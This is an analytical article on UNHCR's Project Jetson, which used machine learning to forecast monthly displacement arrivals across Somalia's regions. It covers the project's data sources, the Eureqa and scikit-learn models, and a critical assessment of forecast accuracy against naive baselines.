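# Project Jetson: UNHCR's experiment in forecasting displacement in Somalia

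## Why UNHCR built Jetson, and who built it

Project Jetson was an experiment in forecasting forced displacement in Somalia. The Innovation Service of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, launched it in 2017 to estimate how many displaced people would arrive in each of the country's 18 regions one month ahead, and later three months ahead. Its machine-learning programs looked for patterns in past records of conflict, weather, market prices and displacement, and projected them forward. If staff knew in advance that thousands of people were about to reach a region, they could, in principle, have food, shelter and medical care waiting.

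An internally displaced person, or IDP, has fled home without crossing an international border, while a refugee has crossed one. For Jetson, refugees were chiefly Somalis who reached Dollo Ado, in southern Ethiopia. Internal and cross-border movements can follow different patterns because governments restrict border crossings. Katherine Hoffmann Pham and Miguel Luengo-Oroz worked on Jetson's later models at UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation initiative. They thought a single model might struggle to capture both movements, and in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (2022) they confined their Somali forecasts to IDPs. They forecast arrivals, the number of displaced people recorded as reaching a region in a given month. The count included movement inside a region, so a family that fled one town in Bay for a camp elsewhere in Bay counted as arrivals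 in Bay.

In December 2018, about 2.6 million of Somalia's 12.3 million people were displaced, according to figures Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz cite. Conflict accounted for 33 percent of displacement and drought for 22 percent, followed by economic hardship and evictions. UN figures in Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026) show more than 3.3 million displaced people in November 2026, with over 800,000 newly displaced between January and September, 70 percent of them by drought.

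Jetson used supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. Each case was one region in one month. The program received facts about that month, such as the number of violent incidents, along with the number of people who later arrived. It adjusted a formula until the results came close to the known arrivals across all the cases. Staff could then enter the latest figures to get a forecast.

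A flexible enough formula can reproduce the accidents of old data and then fail on new data, a fault known as overfitting. Modellers therefore test a program on months left out of its training data. Rahul Nair, an IBM researcher who worked on similar forecasts, described a simple version of this test in *Predicting how a crisis unfolds*, an article on forecasting in aid work. The modeller trains the program on fifteen years of a twenty-year record, then has it forecast the other five, whose outcomes are already known. With monthly records, the test months should come last, because someone forecasting a real crisis has no future data to learn from. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz trained their Somali models on data through December 2018 and tested them on the twenty months from January 2019 to August 2020.

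### The droughts of 2011 and 2017

UNHCR wanted such forecasts because of what happened in 2011, when drought and a long-running conflict caused Somalia's worst famine in 25 years. Hundreds of thousands of Somalis left for neighbouring countries. Nearly 2,000 people arrived at the Ethiopian camps each day, according to Holmstrom's *Project Jetson*, a University of Notre Dame case study that draws on UNHCR's own recollections. The Dollo Ado team spent its whole yearly budget for nutritional screening and protection support within a few months.

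When drought returned in 2017, two UNHCR offices feared a repeat: the Somalia operation, and the Melkadida sub-office that ran the Dollo Ado camps. The Somalia operation asked the Innovation Service for help. According to UNHCR's *Introduction* to its public Jetson wiki, the operation wanted help building planning scenarios with different displacement figures, regardless of why people moved. The Innovation Service proposed using machine learning to produce them. That probably explains why UNHCR has described the project's origin in two ways. UNHCR's *Welcome to Project Jetson*, the wiki's front page of August 2019, says the information management team in Somalia conceived the project and the Innovation Service developed it. UNHCR's page for the project's code credits the Innovation Service with initiating and launching it.

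The request came from practical questions about where people were moving, when they would arrive, how many would come, and whether there would be as many refugees as in 2011. The modellers also wanted to know how far ahead a forecast could be reliable, whether events in one region help to predict arrivals in another, and how much a forecast improves when it uses data on climate and conflict as well as past arrivals. The last question is important because if past arrivals are enough by themselves, most of the work of gathering other data is unnecessary.

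The team also wrote down its working assumptions, which were that people were fleeing areas of conflict, that drought and floods also affected their movement, and that they headed for places where aid was available. UNHCR proposed testing the assumption about drought and floods through focus groups with displaced people and interviews with aid staff. Refugees in Dollo Ado gave the team feedback.

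### The Winter Cell

UNHCR had tried something similar once before, in Europe. On 28 October 2015, as winter approached and refugees kept crossing from Turkey, it set up a small team in the emergency operations room of its Geneva headquarters. António Guterres, then High Commissioner for Refugees, had asked for the team, which UNHCR called the Winter Cell. Its head was on loan from the Innovation Service. UNHCR gave the team's size as five people in a later essay, but as six in a January 2016 news story (UNHCR, 2016).

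Most of the cell's work was reporting. Through the first part of that winter, the cell issued a report and an email seven days a week, along with updates during the day. From December it also produced weekly weather bulletins with the UK Met Office. The forecasting grew out of the morning weather briefings, where the team had the idea of comparing the weather with the flow of people. Team members added other data and built a model of population trends towards the Greek islands.

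The idea was sensible. *Predicting how a crisis unfolds* recounts that IBM researchers built a prototype in 2016 for the route from Greece to Austria and found that fewer refugees reached the Greek islands in winter when the wind was strong. The performance of UNHCR's own model is harder to judge because the agency's essay gives no figures for it.

UNHCR disbanded the team in June 2016, but described the team's approach as the basis for the population simulations that the Innovation Service then began in the Horn of Africa. Those simulations became Jetson. Jetson mainly kept the team's practice of combining outside data with UNHCR's own counts. The forecasting problem was different. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz point out that wind affects a sea crossing on the same day, whereas failed rains may do most of their harm several months later, at harvest time. A model for Somalia therefore had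 to use older data and forecast further ahead.

### What would count as success

UNHCR set three goals for Jetson, which it said would later become the project's main measures of success. The first was to help the two field operations base decisions on evidence and prepare for emergencies. The second was to set a precedent for this kind of research in the humanitarian sector. UNHCR had found little to build on there, because most existing machine learning work dealt with migration in general, which involves different assumptions and influences from forced displacement. The third was to show the value of open data and of coordination between the agencies that collect it.

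UNHCR used the word "open" rather loosely. It counted data as legally open if it was on a public website or if a partner had shared it with UNHCR, either bilaterally or under a formal agreement. Some of the data that went into Jetson was therefore not available to the public.

None of the three goals includes a figure for how accurate the forecasts had to be. Jetson could have met the second and third with poor forecasts, and the first only if somebody in Somalia or Dollo Ado planned differently because of it. Whether Jetson succeeded also depends on which criteria are used, because Holmstrom reports another set from UNHCR's website. Unlike the three goals, that set puts predicting the number of arrivals first, followed by better research for protection purposes and a method for forecasting forced migration.

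Jetson also drifted somewhat from its aim of explaining displacement. UNHCR's project page describes it as an experiment to discover and measure the factors that push people out of one place and pull them to another. In a later article on UNHCR's site, *Quantifying the effects of climate and conflict on forced displacement*, Smith concedes that the project ended up predicting arrivals and did not identify the root causes of displacement. A price that rises whenever people are about to flee can help forecast arrivals even if it has nothing to do with why they flee.

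### The people and the partners

Rebeca Moreno Jiménez, innovation officer and lead data scientist at the Innovation Service, has been the project's public face. She joined UNHCR in 2015 as its first female data scientist, according to *Bridging Technology And Policy* (Essler, 2024), a profile in the magazine of Columbia University's school of international affairs. As a student there, she had worked with a small organisation in Uganda on early warning of violence. Before that, she spent five years at the World Bank's office in Mexico, working partly on open data, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rebeca Moreno Jimenez*.

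Jetson was one of several attempts she made to find warning signs in data that UNHCR did not collect itself. In the slides *Driving Innovation Inside and Outside UNHCR*, Moreno (2019) presented a project with UN Global Pulse that searched some 300 million tweets for hostility towards refugees. Another project used a logic close to Jetson's on a shorter timescale, comparing social media posts about violence in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo with weekly refugee arrivals in neighbouring Angola.

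Sofia Kyriazi, an artificial intelligence engineer, worked on the models. In an interview that UNHCR published, she recalled that the team had to limit itself at first to one pilot region, Bay, and that the early results were often "completely off" even when the program had all the available data to learn from. The team could not yet tell whether the data was unrelated to arrivals or its own approach was wrong. Kyriazi wanted the system to produce a monthly number and also to raise an alert when an unusual movement was coming, which is much harder to forecast than an ordinary month.

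Babusi Nyoni designed the website. It had to work for UNHCR staff in Somalia, whose internet connections were far slower than their Geneva colleagues', and also be clear to the general public. UNHCR's *Methodology*, a wiki page last edited in September 2020, lists a technical team of one designer, two data scientists and one artificial intelligence engineer. Hoffmann Pham credits Moreno Jiménez and Kyriazi jointly with leading Jetson's development and designing the first experiments.

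UN Global Pulse did more to change the models than any other outside partner. Through its Data Fellows programme, it worked on the second round, standardising the collection of input data, extending the forecasts from one month to three, and building an internal dashboard where users could compare the models. The Uptake Foundation trained UNHCR's team. The University of Essex contributed research on satellite images, and Omdena, a network of volunteer engineers, later joined that work.

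The Protection and Return Monitoring Network (PRMN), whose interviewers work at checkpoints and camps across Somalia, supplied Jetson's counts of displaced people. The UN's food and weather agencies supplied figures on climate and prices. Jetson also used data from ACLED, which records violent incidents around the world. UNHCR thanked ACLED, adding that ACLED's staff probably did not know Jetson was using their data.

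### From launch to disuse

UNHCR's *Project Jetson* website, as it stood in July 2019, dates the launch to May 2017. By August 2017, UNHCR was presenting Jetson online as an experimental project.

| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 to 2018 | Experiment 1, forecasting one month ahead, partly with commercial software | UNHCR |
| 2018 onwards | Experiment 2, forecasting one and three months ahead with open-source programs | UNHCR |
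| April 2018 to April 2019 | Months for which the public chart shows forecasts beside actual arrivals | Holmstrom |
| July 2019 | Third version of the public site, with plans for new regions and a package that field offices could install | UNHCR |
| 2019 | Planned start of Experiment 3, forecasting three months ahead or more | UNHCR |
| August 2020 | Last month of data in the Global Pulse study | Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz |
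| January 2022 | Date of the Global Pulse study | Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz |

The site's version numbers do not match the experiment numbers, so version 3 of the site is unrelated to Experiment 3. Versions 1 and 2 presented the concept with simulated arrivals, and version 3 was the first to focus on monthly forecasts.

UNHCR planned Experiment 3 around a gravity model, which estimates the flow between two places from their characteristics and the distance between them. The wiki page now headed *Experiment 3* instead describes a procedure for measuring drought from satellite images. The procedure compares the vegetation in each Somali region with that of earlier years and does not forecast arrivals. This is the Essex work, which Grigorios Kalliatakis started in 2019 and Bruno Arcanjo, a doctoral student, took over in May 2021.

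Research thus continued after the public forecasts had gone out of date. In September 2020 the newest forecast on display was still for April 2019, and Holmstrom, writing in 2022, found a warning on the map that its information was outdated. In January 2022 Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still called their models a work in progress and wanted to improve them before deployment.

UNHCR has documented that Jetson ended, but little else about its end. Smith, in an undated article that must have been written after May 2021, describes Jetson as "no longer in operational use" but does not say when or why it stopped. Holmstrom blames inconsistent forecasts and points to the team's trouble in getting timely data from conflict zones. This explanation is plausible, but Holmstrom was an outsider who inferred it from a map that nobody had updated. Staffing could also have mattered. UNHCR recommended that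 one or two specialists regularly maintain the system, but did not say whether Jetson had them after 2019.

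## What data went in and how the models worked

The arrivals figures that Jetson tried to forecast came from interviews. According to UNHCR's *Protection & Return Monitoring Network (PRMN) Notes on methodology* (2017), the Norwegian Refugee Council ran PRMN for the agency through 39 local organisations. Their monitors interviewed displaced families at camps, transit sites and border crossings, usually as the families arrived. At some sites, the monitors instead asked a well-informed person about a whole group. They recorded where people had come from and one main reason for leaving, and Council staff checked each report before approving it.

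The modellers then totalled arrivals by region and month. From 2011 to 2020, according to Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, the average was 3,036 arrivals per region per month, but the median was only 657, because some regions and months with very high arrivals raised the average. Banadir, which contains the capital, Mogadishu, averaged 10,552 arrivals a month, and Nugaal averaged 474.

UNHCR also wanted forecasts for refugees, so it added Dollo Ado as a nineteenth "region". UNHCR's *2. Input Data*, a Jetson wiki page from August 2020, explains that the team treated the area's five camps as one place and took arrival numbers from the Melkadida sub-office's registration records. These numbers came from official registration, whereas the other eighteen series came from PRMN, which counted only the people its monitors met or heard about.

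PRMN did not count everyone who was displaced. UNHCR described the figures as signs of potentially larger movements and warned that monitors could miss people who fled briefly and then went back. In 2014 the agency merged earlier monitoring systems into PRMN, so Jetson's training data comes from both before and after the merger. PRMN was still the best source available. Van Houten and Pugh (2020), in *Evaluation of the Protection and Return Monitoring Network (PRMN) Project In Somalia*, found that it was the biggest network of its kind in the country, with 37 local partners collecting data in 117 districts, though they listed data quality and completeness among its problems. A model trained on these figures forecasts how many people the monitors will record, which can rise because more people are fleeing or because more monitors are working.

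### Goats, water and violence

To choose the inputs, UNHCR read earlier research and asked its field staff and refugees. Conflict data was the easiest to get, since programs could download ACLED's records directly. For each region and month, Jetson used the number of violent incidents and demonstrations and the number of deaths. The weather data took more work. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) eventually emailed its rain-gauge readings as spreadsheets. It published river levels as graphs, so the team wrote a program to read the numbers off them.

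Refugees suggested using two market prices, those of a drum of water and a local goat. Goats may die on a long journey without water or pasture, so families sell them before they leave. When many families sell at once, the price drops, and this may happen before they arrive somewhere else. Babusi Nyoni recalled in Reuters' *Tracking goats and bleach, artificial intelligence helps out in crises* that data was so scarce that the team struggled to meet its monthly deadlines. He said the team then realised that a fall in goat prices could signal displacement.

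The idea is appealing because it gives a sign of people's plans without asking them. But the sign is ambiguous, because in a drought herders may also sell animals they can no longer feed and then stay where they are.

The team at first left out three other inputs it had considered. Remittances, the money that relatives abroad send home, might draw people to a place, but the company that held the data considered it commercially sensitive and did not release it. Cholera might drive people out, but the records were organized by epidemiological week, and the team had trouble converting them to calendar months. It later found a software package that does this and included cholera in Experiment 2. Cash aid might draw people in or drive them out, but only two years of regional figures existed.

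### Months with no record

Each PRMN record describes people who arrived, so a month with no record for Sanaag could mean that nobody arrived or that no monitor was there to record arrivals. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz treated every such month as missing because low monthly counts were rare in the data. If quiet months were common, we would expect to see many months with five or ten arrivals. The choice is reasonable, but it means that their models never learned from months with no recorded arrivals. UNHCR's more recent *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026), which uses refugee registrations to estimate how many people leave each square of a grid across 25 countries, had to deal with the opposite problem of too many zeros, along with a few short spikes.

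Under this rule, Sanaag was missing 53 percent of its monthly values, Galgaduud 44 percent, Nugaal 41 percent and Hiraan 36 percent. Banadir and Lower Juba were missing almost none.

In Experiment 1, UNHCR filled gaps using multivariate imputation by chained equations, which estimates each missing value from the other variables, then repeats the process, using earlier estimates to improve later ones. The technique is standard but works badly when most of a series is missing. A formula for Sanaag would have been fitted to more estimates than real counts. The team also had to clean the rain data, because a broken gauge gave a reading of .999 while a dry day gave 0. It threw out stations that lacked more than half their readings and averaged the available days for the rest.

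For Experiment 2, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz dropped months without an arrivals figure from the training data, reasoning that a model might otherwise just learn how the gaps had been filled. They filled gaps in the inputs with the last known value, or with zero if there was no earlier value. They added a yes-or-no marker to show that the real value was missing, because a goat price of zero would otherwise look like a market crash. The marker might also help the forecast if records tend to stop when fighting starts.

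None of this accounts for the people whom nobody counted. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz acknowledge that the months with missing data may be the ones with the most violence and displacement. Their models therefore forecast measurable displacement in places that monitors can reach. They say these forecasts are still useful because aid workers would struggle to reach the other places anyway.

PRMN interviews people on arrival, so it can still count someone who escapes from a closed area to an open one. It misses people who flee from one part of a closed area to another, and short moves of this kind are very common in Somalia. In Hiraan, 91 percent of the recorded movement stayed inside the region.

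UNHCR's list of the regions that PRMN covered in 2017 left out Sanaag, Nugaal and Togdheer. The gaps in Sanaag's record may be due as much to a lack of staff as to fighting.

### Experiment 1: a formula for each region

In an ordinary regression, the modeller chooses the form of the equation beforehand, for example that arrivals equal some number times violent incidents plus some number times rainfall, and the computer finds the numbers. Symbolic regression finds the form as well. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) defines it as a search through concise mathematical expressions for the one that best fits a dataset. A typical program builds random formulas from parts such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, scores them against the data, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones.

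UNHCR used a commercial program of this type called Eureqa, which came out of an artificial intelligence laboratory at Cornell University. In the month Jetson began, the machine-learning company DataRobot (2017) announced that it had bought Eureqa's maker. DataRobot promises in its product documentation that Eureqa produces formulas experts can read, works well with small datasets, and keeps only the strongest predictors. These features would have suited a team with a few years of monthly data.

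Sofia Kyriazi told UNHCR that Eureqa came with few examples of forecasting over time, and that the team learned from online forums how to make it forecast a month ahead. The moving averages in its formulas also confused people outside UNHCR. In *sma, mma and wma building blocks*, Messier (2013) asked other users which months such an average included.

According to a version of UNHCR's *3. Methodology* from before September 2020, the team divided the data for each region in 20 different ways. It then rewrote the resulting formulas in R, a statistical programming language, and compared their forecasts with actual arrivals. Kyriazi spoke of a single "winner" that went into the final application, while UN Global Pulse describes a dashboard that showed the three best models.

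Moreno's 2019 slides include the formula for Bay and the full list of inputs from which Eureqa could choose. The list has 151 entries, nine of which are river measurements. The others cover, for almost every region, violent incidents, deaths, water prices, goat prices, rainfall, and the numbers of people who had arrived, had left, or apparently meant to go there.

The training data ran from January 2010 to June or September 2017, which is 90 or 93 months. UNHCR's *3b. Experiment 2* gives January 2011 as the start of the arrivals records, and if that is right, the training data was a year shorter. In either case, Eureqa had far more inputs than months of data.

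The formula it found uses 12 of the 151. With letters in place of the longer terms, it is:

$$\text{Arrivals in Bay} = \max\big(\max(A,\; W + R + M + L) - J,\; V\big)$$

Here "max" means the larger of two values. Unless the table gives another period, each figure is from the month before the forecast month.

| Term | What it contains |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Arrivals in Awdal |
| $W$ | 0.000127 × price of a water drum in Bakool × arrivals in Awdal |
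| $R$ | Logarithm of rainfall in Lower Juba × median arrivals in Bari over eleven months |
| $M$ | 0.00000212 × people leaving Mudug × people leaving Middle Shabelle × ten-month average of people bound for Nugaal |
| $L$ | People who left Sool fifteen months before |
| $J$ | People bound for Lower Juba |
| $V$ | 0.806 × (violent incidents in Awdal)² × deaths in Sool × people bound for Bari |

The program takes the larger of last month's arrivals in Awdal and the sum of $W$, $R$, $M$ and $L$, then subtracts $J$. The forecast is the larger of that result and $V$. It cannot be negative because $V$ is never below zero.

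A few of these terms make some sense by themselves. Bakool borders Bay, for example, and expensive water there could well be a sign of drought. But the formula multiplies the water price by arrivals in Awdal, in the far north-west, hundreds of kilometres from Bay. It also uses the logarithm of rainfall in Lower Juba, so a wetter month there raises the forecast for Bay, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a drought. Zero has no logarithm, so the rainfall term has no value after a completely dry month unless someone adjusts the data.

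The conflict term is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If Awdal had two violent incidents in a month, five people died in Sool, and 100 people were heading for Bari, $V$ would be about 1,600. With four incidents in Awdal, it would be about 6,400. Two more incidents in Awdal, at the other end of the country from Bay, could therefore add thousands of people to the forecast for Bay.

The formula includes no goat prices, although Eureqa had them for all 18 regions. It also includes no data about Bay itself. Eureqa had Bay's violence, rainfall and prices but used none of them, and it did not have Bay's own past arrivals. This gap is strange because, by the shares that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz report for 2011 to 2020, about four in five of the people who arrived somewhere in Bay had come from elsewhere in Bay.

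Eureqa most likely found numbers that happened to rise and fall with arrivals in Bay. Even if all 151 inputs had been random noise, on average seven or eight would have passed the usual one-in-twenty test for a correlation. Eureqa could also square the inputs, multiply them together and shift them in time, which gave it many more chances to find a match. Some of the matches may reflect a shared cause. The 2017 drought affected much of the country, so arrivals in Awdal and in Bay could have climbed together without either influencing the other.

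A term in such a formula is therefore not evidence that violence in Awdal, or anything else in the table, causes people to move to Bay. The absence of goat prices shows only that Eureqa got a good enough fit without them, and does not refute what the refugees said about goats.

UNHCR looked for more reliable patterns by counting which "influencers" recurred across its formulas. A variable that appears in many formulas deserves more attention than one that appears once. But the 20 divisions of the data for each region reused largely the same months, so a chance pattern in those months could also make a variable recur.

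### Experiment 2: one model for all regions

UNHCR tried at least 12 modelling programs, most of which met only three or four of its five requirements. One requirement was that the program could run on UNHCR's own computers, so that sensitive data could stay there. The team also had an unspecified licensing problem with its commercial software. It decided to switch to open-source tools, although it acknowledged that some of the commercial ones were very accurate and fast.

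For Experiment 2, UNHCR tested Eureqa and another product, H2O.ai, before choosing scikit-learn, a free library for the programming language Python. It gave reproducibility and intelligibility as its reasons. Free software helps with reproducibility because anyone can rerun it. Intelligibility is a surprising reason to move away from Eureqa, whose main attraction was its readable formulas. However, the Bay formula shows that people can read every term of a formula and still not know why it should work.

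The larger change was to train one model on all 18 Somali regions together. In the data that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz used, this raised the number of cases from 116 months for a single region to 2,088 region-months, before they removed the gaps. They expected a pooled model to be less prone to overfitting the history of any one region, and the team no longer had to maintain 18 models. UNHCR recognised that the pooled model might suit each region less well.

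The list of inputs also grew. It now included:

- the prices of wheat flour, sorghum, petrol, charcoal and firewood, as well as water and goats
- the daily wage and the exchange rate
- cases of cholera, malaria and measles, cholera deaths, and hospital admissions for malnutrition
- vegetation cover, as well as rainfall and river levels

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz also list the rate at which goats exchange for cereals. This usefully refines the refugees' idea, because a goat's price in shillings can rise with general inflation even while the goat trades for less food.

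For most inputs, the model used values from 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 months before the forecast month. The shortest delay was three months because forecasts were made three months ahead, when newer data did not yet exist. The longer delays allowed for slow effects, such as those of a failed harvest, and seasonal ones, such as yearly floods. The model received these values for every region, including the one being forecast.

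UNHCR names 18 monthly measures apart from river levels. If all of them existed for all 18 regions, six delays of each would come to 1,944 inputs. The training data up to August 2018 held at most 1,602 cases, each covering one region in one month. Pooling the regions increased the number of cases, but the delays also increased the number of inputs, so the model would still have had more inputs than cases.

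UNHCR also supplied the driving distance, driving time and shortest straight-line distance between regions, and whether two regions share a border. These data were sensible to include because most Somali displacement happens within a region or between neighbouring ones. Some types of model could make more use of the distances than others. The distance from Bay to Bakool never changes, so in a simple linear model it adds little to a marker identifying the region as Bay.

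The team tried several families of model, since nobody knew beforehand which would work best. Ridge and lasso regression were the simplest. Both add up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and both penalise large weights so that the model does not lean too heavily on accidents in the data. Ridge regression chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

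where $y_i$ is the real number of arrivals, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. It therefore picks out a shorter list of inputs, a valuable property with nearly 2,000 to choose from. In both methods a given rise in local violence adds the same number of people to the forecast for Bay as to the forecast for Awdal.

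Decision trees do not have this restriction. A tree splits past cases by a series of questions, such as whether a region had more than 40 violent incidents, and forecasts the average arrivals in the group that the new case falls into. Violence can therefore strongly affect the forecast for one region and barely affect it for another. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different sample of the cases. The team tried the boosting programs AdaBoost and XGBoost, which build models one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Because a tree forecasts an average of past cases, neither a single tree nor a random forest can forecast more arrivals than the largest number in its training data, which makes them less suited to warning of an exceptional crisis.

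The last family of models was neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of simple calculations and adjust the weights in each layer during training. One type, the long short-term memory network, processes the months in order and can carry information forward from earlier ones. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz gave theirs the previous 12 months of arrivals. Such networks usually need far more data than was available for Somalia.

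All the models forecast raw numbers of people. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz considered using logarithms, which would have made a jump from 10 to 100 arrivals count as much as one from 1,000 to 10,000. They decided against it after field staff said that accuracy in the busiest regions should come first. As a result, training rewarded accuracy in Banadir much more than accuracy in Nugaal.

The gravity model that UNHCR planned for Experiment 3 would have needed counts of people moving between each pair of regions, as well as the total arriving in each region.

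## How accurate the forecasts were

UNHCR published high accuracy figures for Jetson's first models. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tested later models on months that were not in the training data, and the best did about as well as a running average of past arrivals. The two teams evaluated different models and measured accuracy in different ways.

### Three forecasts for Bay

Moreno's slides compare three forecasts of arrivals in Bay, the project's pilot region, with the number of people who arrived. The slides don't give the year, but the forecasts were probably for 2017, because the training data for some of the early models ended that September.

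| Month | Time of forecast | Forecast | Arrivals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 1 week before | 9,062 | 10,003 | 941 too low (9%) |
| November | 2 weeks before | 8,928 | 7,750 | 1,178 too high (15%) |
| December | 3 weeks before | 9,468 | 9,881 | 413 too low (4%) |

The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the errors, whether high or low. Here it is 844 people. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. For Bay it is about 903. R² compares the squared errors with those from guessing the average of the actual figures every time. With $y_i$ for arrivals, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $\bar{y}$ for average arrivals:

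$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2} \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An R² of 1 means the forecasts matched arrivals perfectly, and 0 means they were no more accurate than predicting the average every month. The three Bay forecasts have an R² of 0.24, even though their typical error was about 10 percent. Arrivals did not vary much over the three months, so predicting their average would also have given small errors. With only three months of data, though, the R² means very little.

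To judge whether an error of 844 is good, we need a naive baseline, a forecast made from past arrivals alone. The simplest one repeats the previous month's figure. Its error would have been 2,253 for November (a forecast of 10,003), about twice Jetson's, and 2,131 for December (a forecast of 7,750), about five times Jetson's.

However, if "3 weeks" means three weeks before December began, November's total was not yet known, so a forecaster could not have repeated it for December. The latest full month would have been October. Repeating October's figure of 10,003 gives an error of 122, smaller than Jetson's 413.

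The forecasts also varied much less than arrivals. They fell in November and rose in December, as arrivals did, but stayed between 8,928 and 9,468 while arrivals ranged from 7,750 to 10,003. Guessing 9,000 every month would have given an MAE of 1,045, not much higher than Jetson's. Three months in one region are too few to distinguish skill from luck, and arrivals didn't surge suddenly in any of them. Bay was also where the team had worked longest, so it may not be typical of the other 17 regions.

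### What "75% to 99% accuracy" might mean

For the project as a whole, Moreno's slides give an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the region and the model. UNHCR's 2019 website advertises "75% to 99% accuracy" for regional arrivals but does not define accuracy.

A percentage of correct answers makes sense when a forecast is either right or wrong, but a forecast of 9,062 people is almost never exactly right. UNHCR might have calculated the percentage by subtracting the percentage error from 100, or by counting the months in which arrivals fell within some range. Its wiki is also inconsistent, using the abbreviation PCC for two measures. The methodology page defines it as the proportion of months predicted correctly, while UNHCR's *Experiment 2* defines it as the ratio of predicted to true values.

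The ratio of total forecast arrivals to total actual arrivals can hide large errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low. Over the three months in Bay, Jetson forecast 27,458 arrivals and 27,634 people came, a ratio of 99.4 percent, even though the November forecast was 15 percent too high. There is no evidence that UNHCR calculated its website figure this way, but without a definition the figure cannot support any particular claim about forecasting.

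UNHCR's website defines R² as how closely a model matches historical data and MAE as the measure of its error in future months, so the R² range of 0.70 to 0.95 probably describes fit to past data. OECD's *How can the model be evaluated?*, a guide to migration forecasting, warns that a good fit to past data does not prove that a model can predict. It recommends setting aside the latest observations, forecasting them, and checking whether a simple benchmark would have done better.

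This warning applies strongly to Experiment 1, where Eureqa had far more inputs than months of data, so it could easily overfit. A high R² on those months would be expected whether or not the formula captured a real relationship.

### How UNHCR tested its models

In Experiment 1, Eureqa split the months in half at random, then built each formula on one half and tested it on the other. UNHCR did this 20 times for each region, ten with data up to June 2017 and ten with data up to September 2017.

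Splitting the data at random into a training half and a test half is a poor way to test a forecast. If April 2017 fell in the test half and March and May in the training half, Eureqa would already have fitted its formula to the 2017 drought, including a month after the one being tested. The formula could do well in such a test and still forecast badly when conditions changed.

UNHCR also kept back two later sets of months, one starting in July 2017 and the other in October 2017. These were a much better test because they came after all of Eureqa's training data. If they ran to April 2018, the date UNHCR gives as an example, they contained ten and seven months, a short record for choosing among 20 formulas. If the team picked its "winner" by comparing forecasts with those same months, the winner's score would overstate its skill, since at least one of the 20 is likely to do well by luck.

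The scores from training and from the later months are not comparable because they use different measures. During training, Eureqa reported R², MAE and the largest single error. Because of the licensing problem, UNHCR no longer had the software when it evaluated the later months, so it switched to other measures, including the correlation between forecasts and arrivals. Correlation is not affected by scale, so forecasts of exactly half the true number every month would correlate perfectly with arrivals.

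Experiment 2 had a sounder design. UNHCR trained its models on data up to August 2018 (another wiki page gives June) and tested them on the months that followed. To choose settings, the team used an expanding window: it trained a model on the earliest months, tested it on the next few, added those to the training data, and repeated. Each model was therefore tested only on months later than its training data. UNHCR also compared its models with four kinds of naive baseline, which it called a "sanity check".

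### The Global Pulse results

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz used the same approach with more data and tested their models on the months from January 2019 to August 2020. The table gives the RMSE in numbers of people, and lower is better. The baselines are in italics. The perceptron is a basic neural network.

| Forecast | 1 month ahead: training | 1 month ahead: test | 3 months ahead: training | 3 months ahead: test |
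|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 6,660 | 6,288 | 6,811 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,152 | 6,389 | 6,709 | 7,015 |
| *Average of all past months* | 7,683 | 6,437 | 7,767 | 6,512 |
| Lasso regression | 6,084 | 6,449 | 6,457 | 7,267 |
| Random forest | 5,760 | 6,471 | 5,564 | 6,754 |
| *Weighted average, 23 months* | 7,303 | 6,546 | 7,600 | 6,674 |
| Long short-term memory network | 1,377 | 6,555 | 1,449 | 7,195 |
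| *Weighted average, 8 months* | 7,195 | 6,601 | 7,794 | 6,702 |
| AdaBoost | 5,424 | 6,631 | 4,962 | 7,361 |
| *Average of last 12 months* | 7,428 | 6,632 | 7,739 | 6,774 |
| XGBoost | 7,239 | 6,965 | 5,849 | 6,749 |
| Decision tree | 6,791 | 7,853 | 6,421 | 6,936 |
| *Arrivals 12 months earlier* | 9,167 | 8,487 | 9,150 | 8,537 |
| *Arrivals in the previous month* | 8,294 | 8,594 | – | – |

One month ahead, the perceptron beat the average of the region's arrivals in all past months by 149 people, or about 2 percent. Ridge regression beat that average by less than 1 percent, and the other six machine-learning models did worse. Three months ahead, the average beat all eight models, even though they had data on violence, prices, disease and weather.

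The margins are too small to declare a winner. A modeller has to choose a baseline before seeing the test results, and the 23-month weighted average was the best baseline in training at three months. Its test error was 6,674, almost the same as the perceptron's 6,669. Choosing the perceptron from the eight models would also have required hindsight, because its training error was among the higher ones.

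RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so a few bad misses can push it well above the typical error. If 19 of 20 forecasts are wrong by 1,000 people and one is wrong by 28,000, the MAE is 2,350 but the RMSE is about 6,300. A few such misses could account for much of the RMSE above 6,000 for Somalia, where arrivals averaged 3,255 but reached 76,267 in one region in one month.

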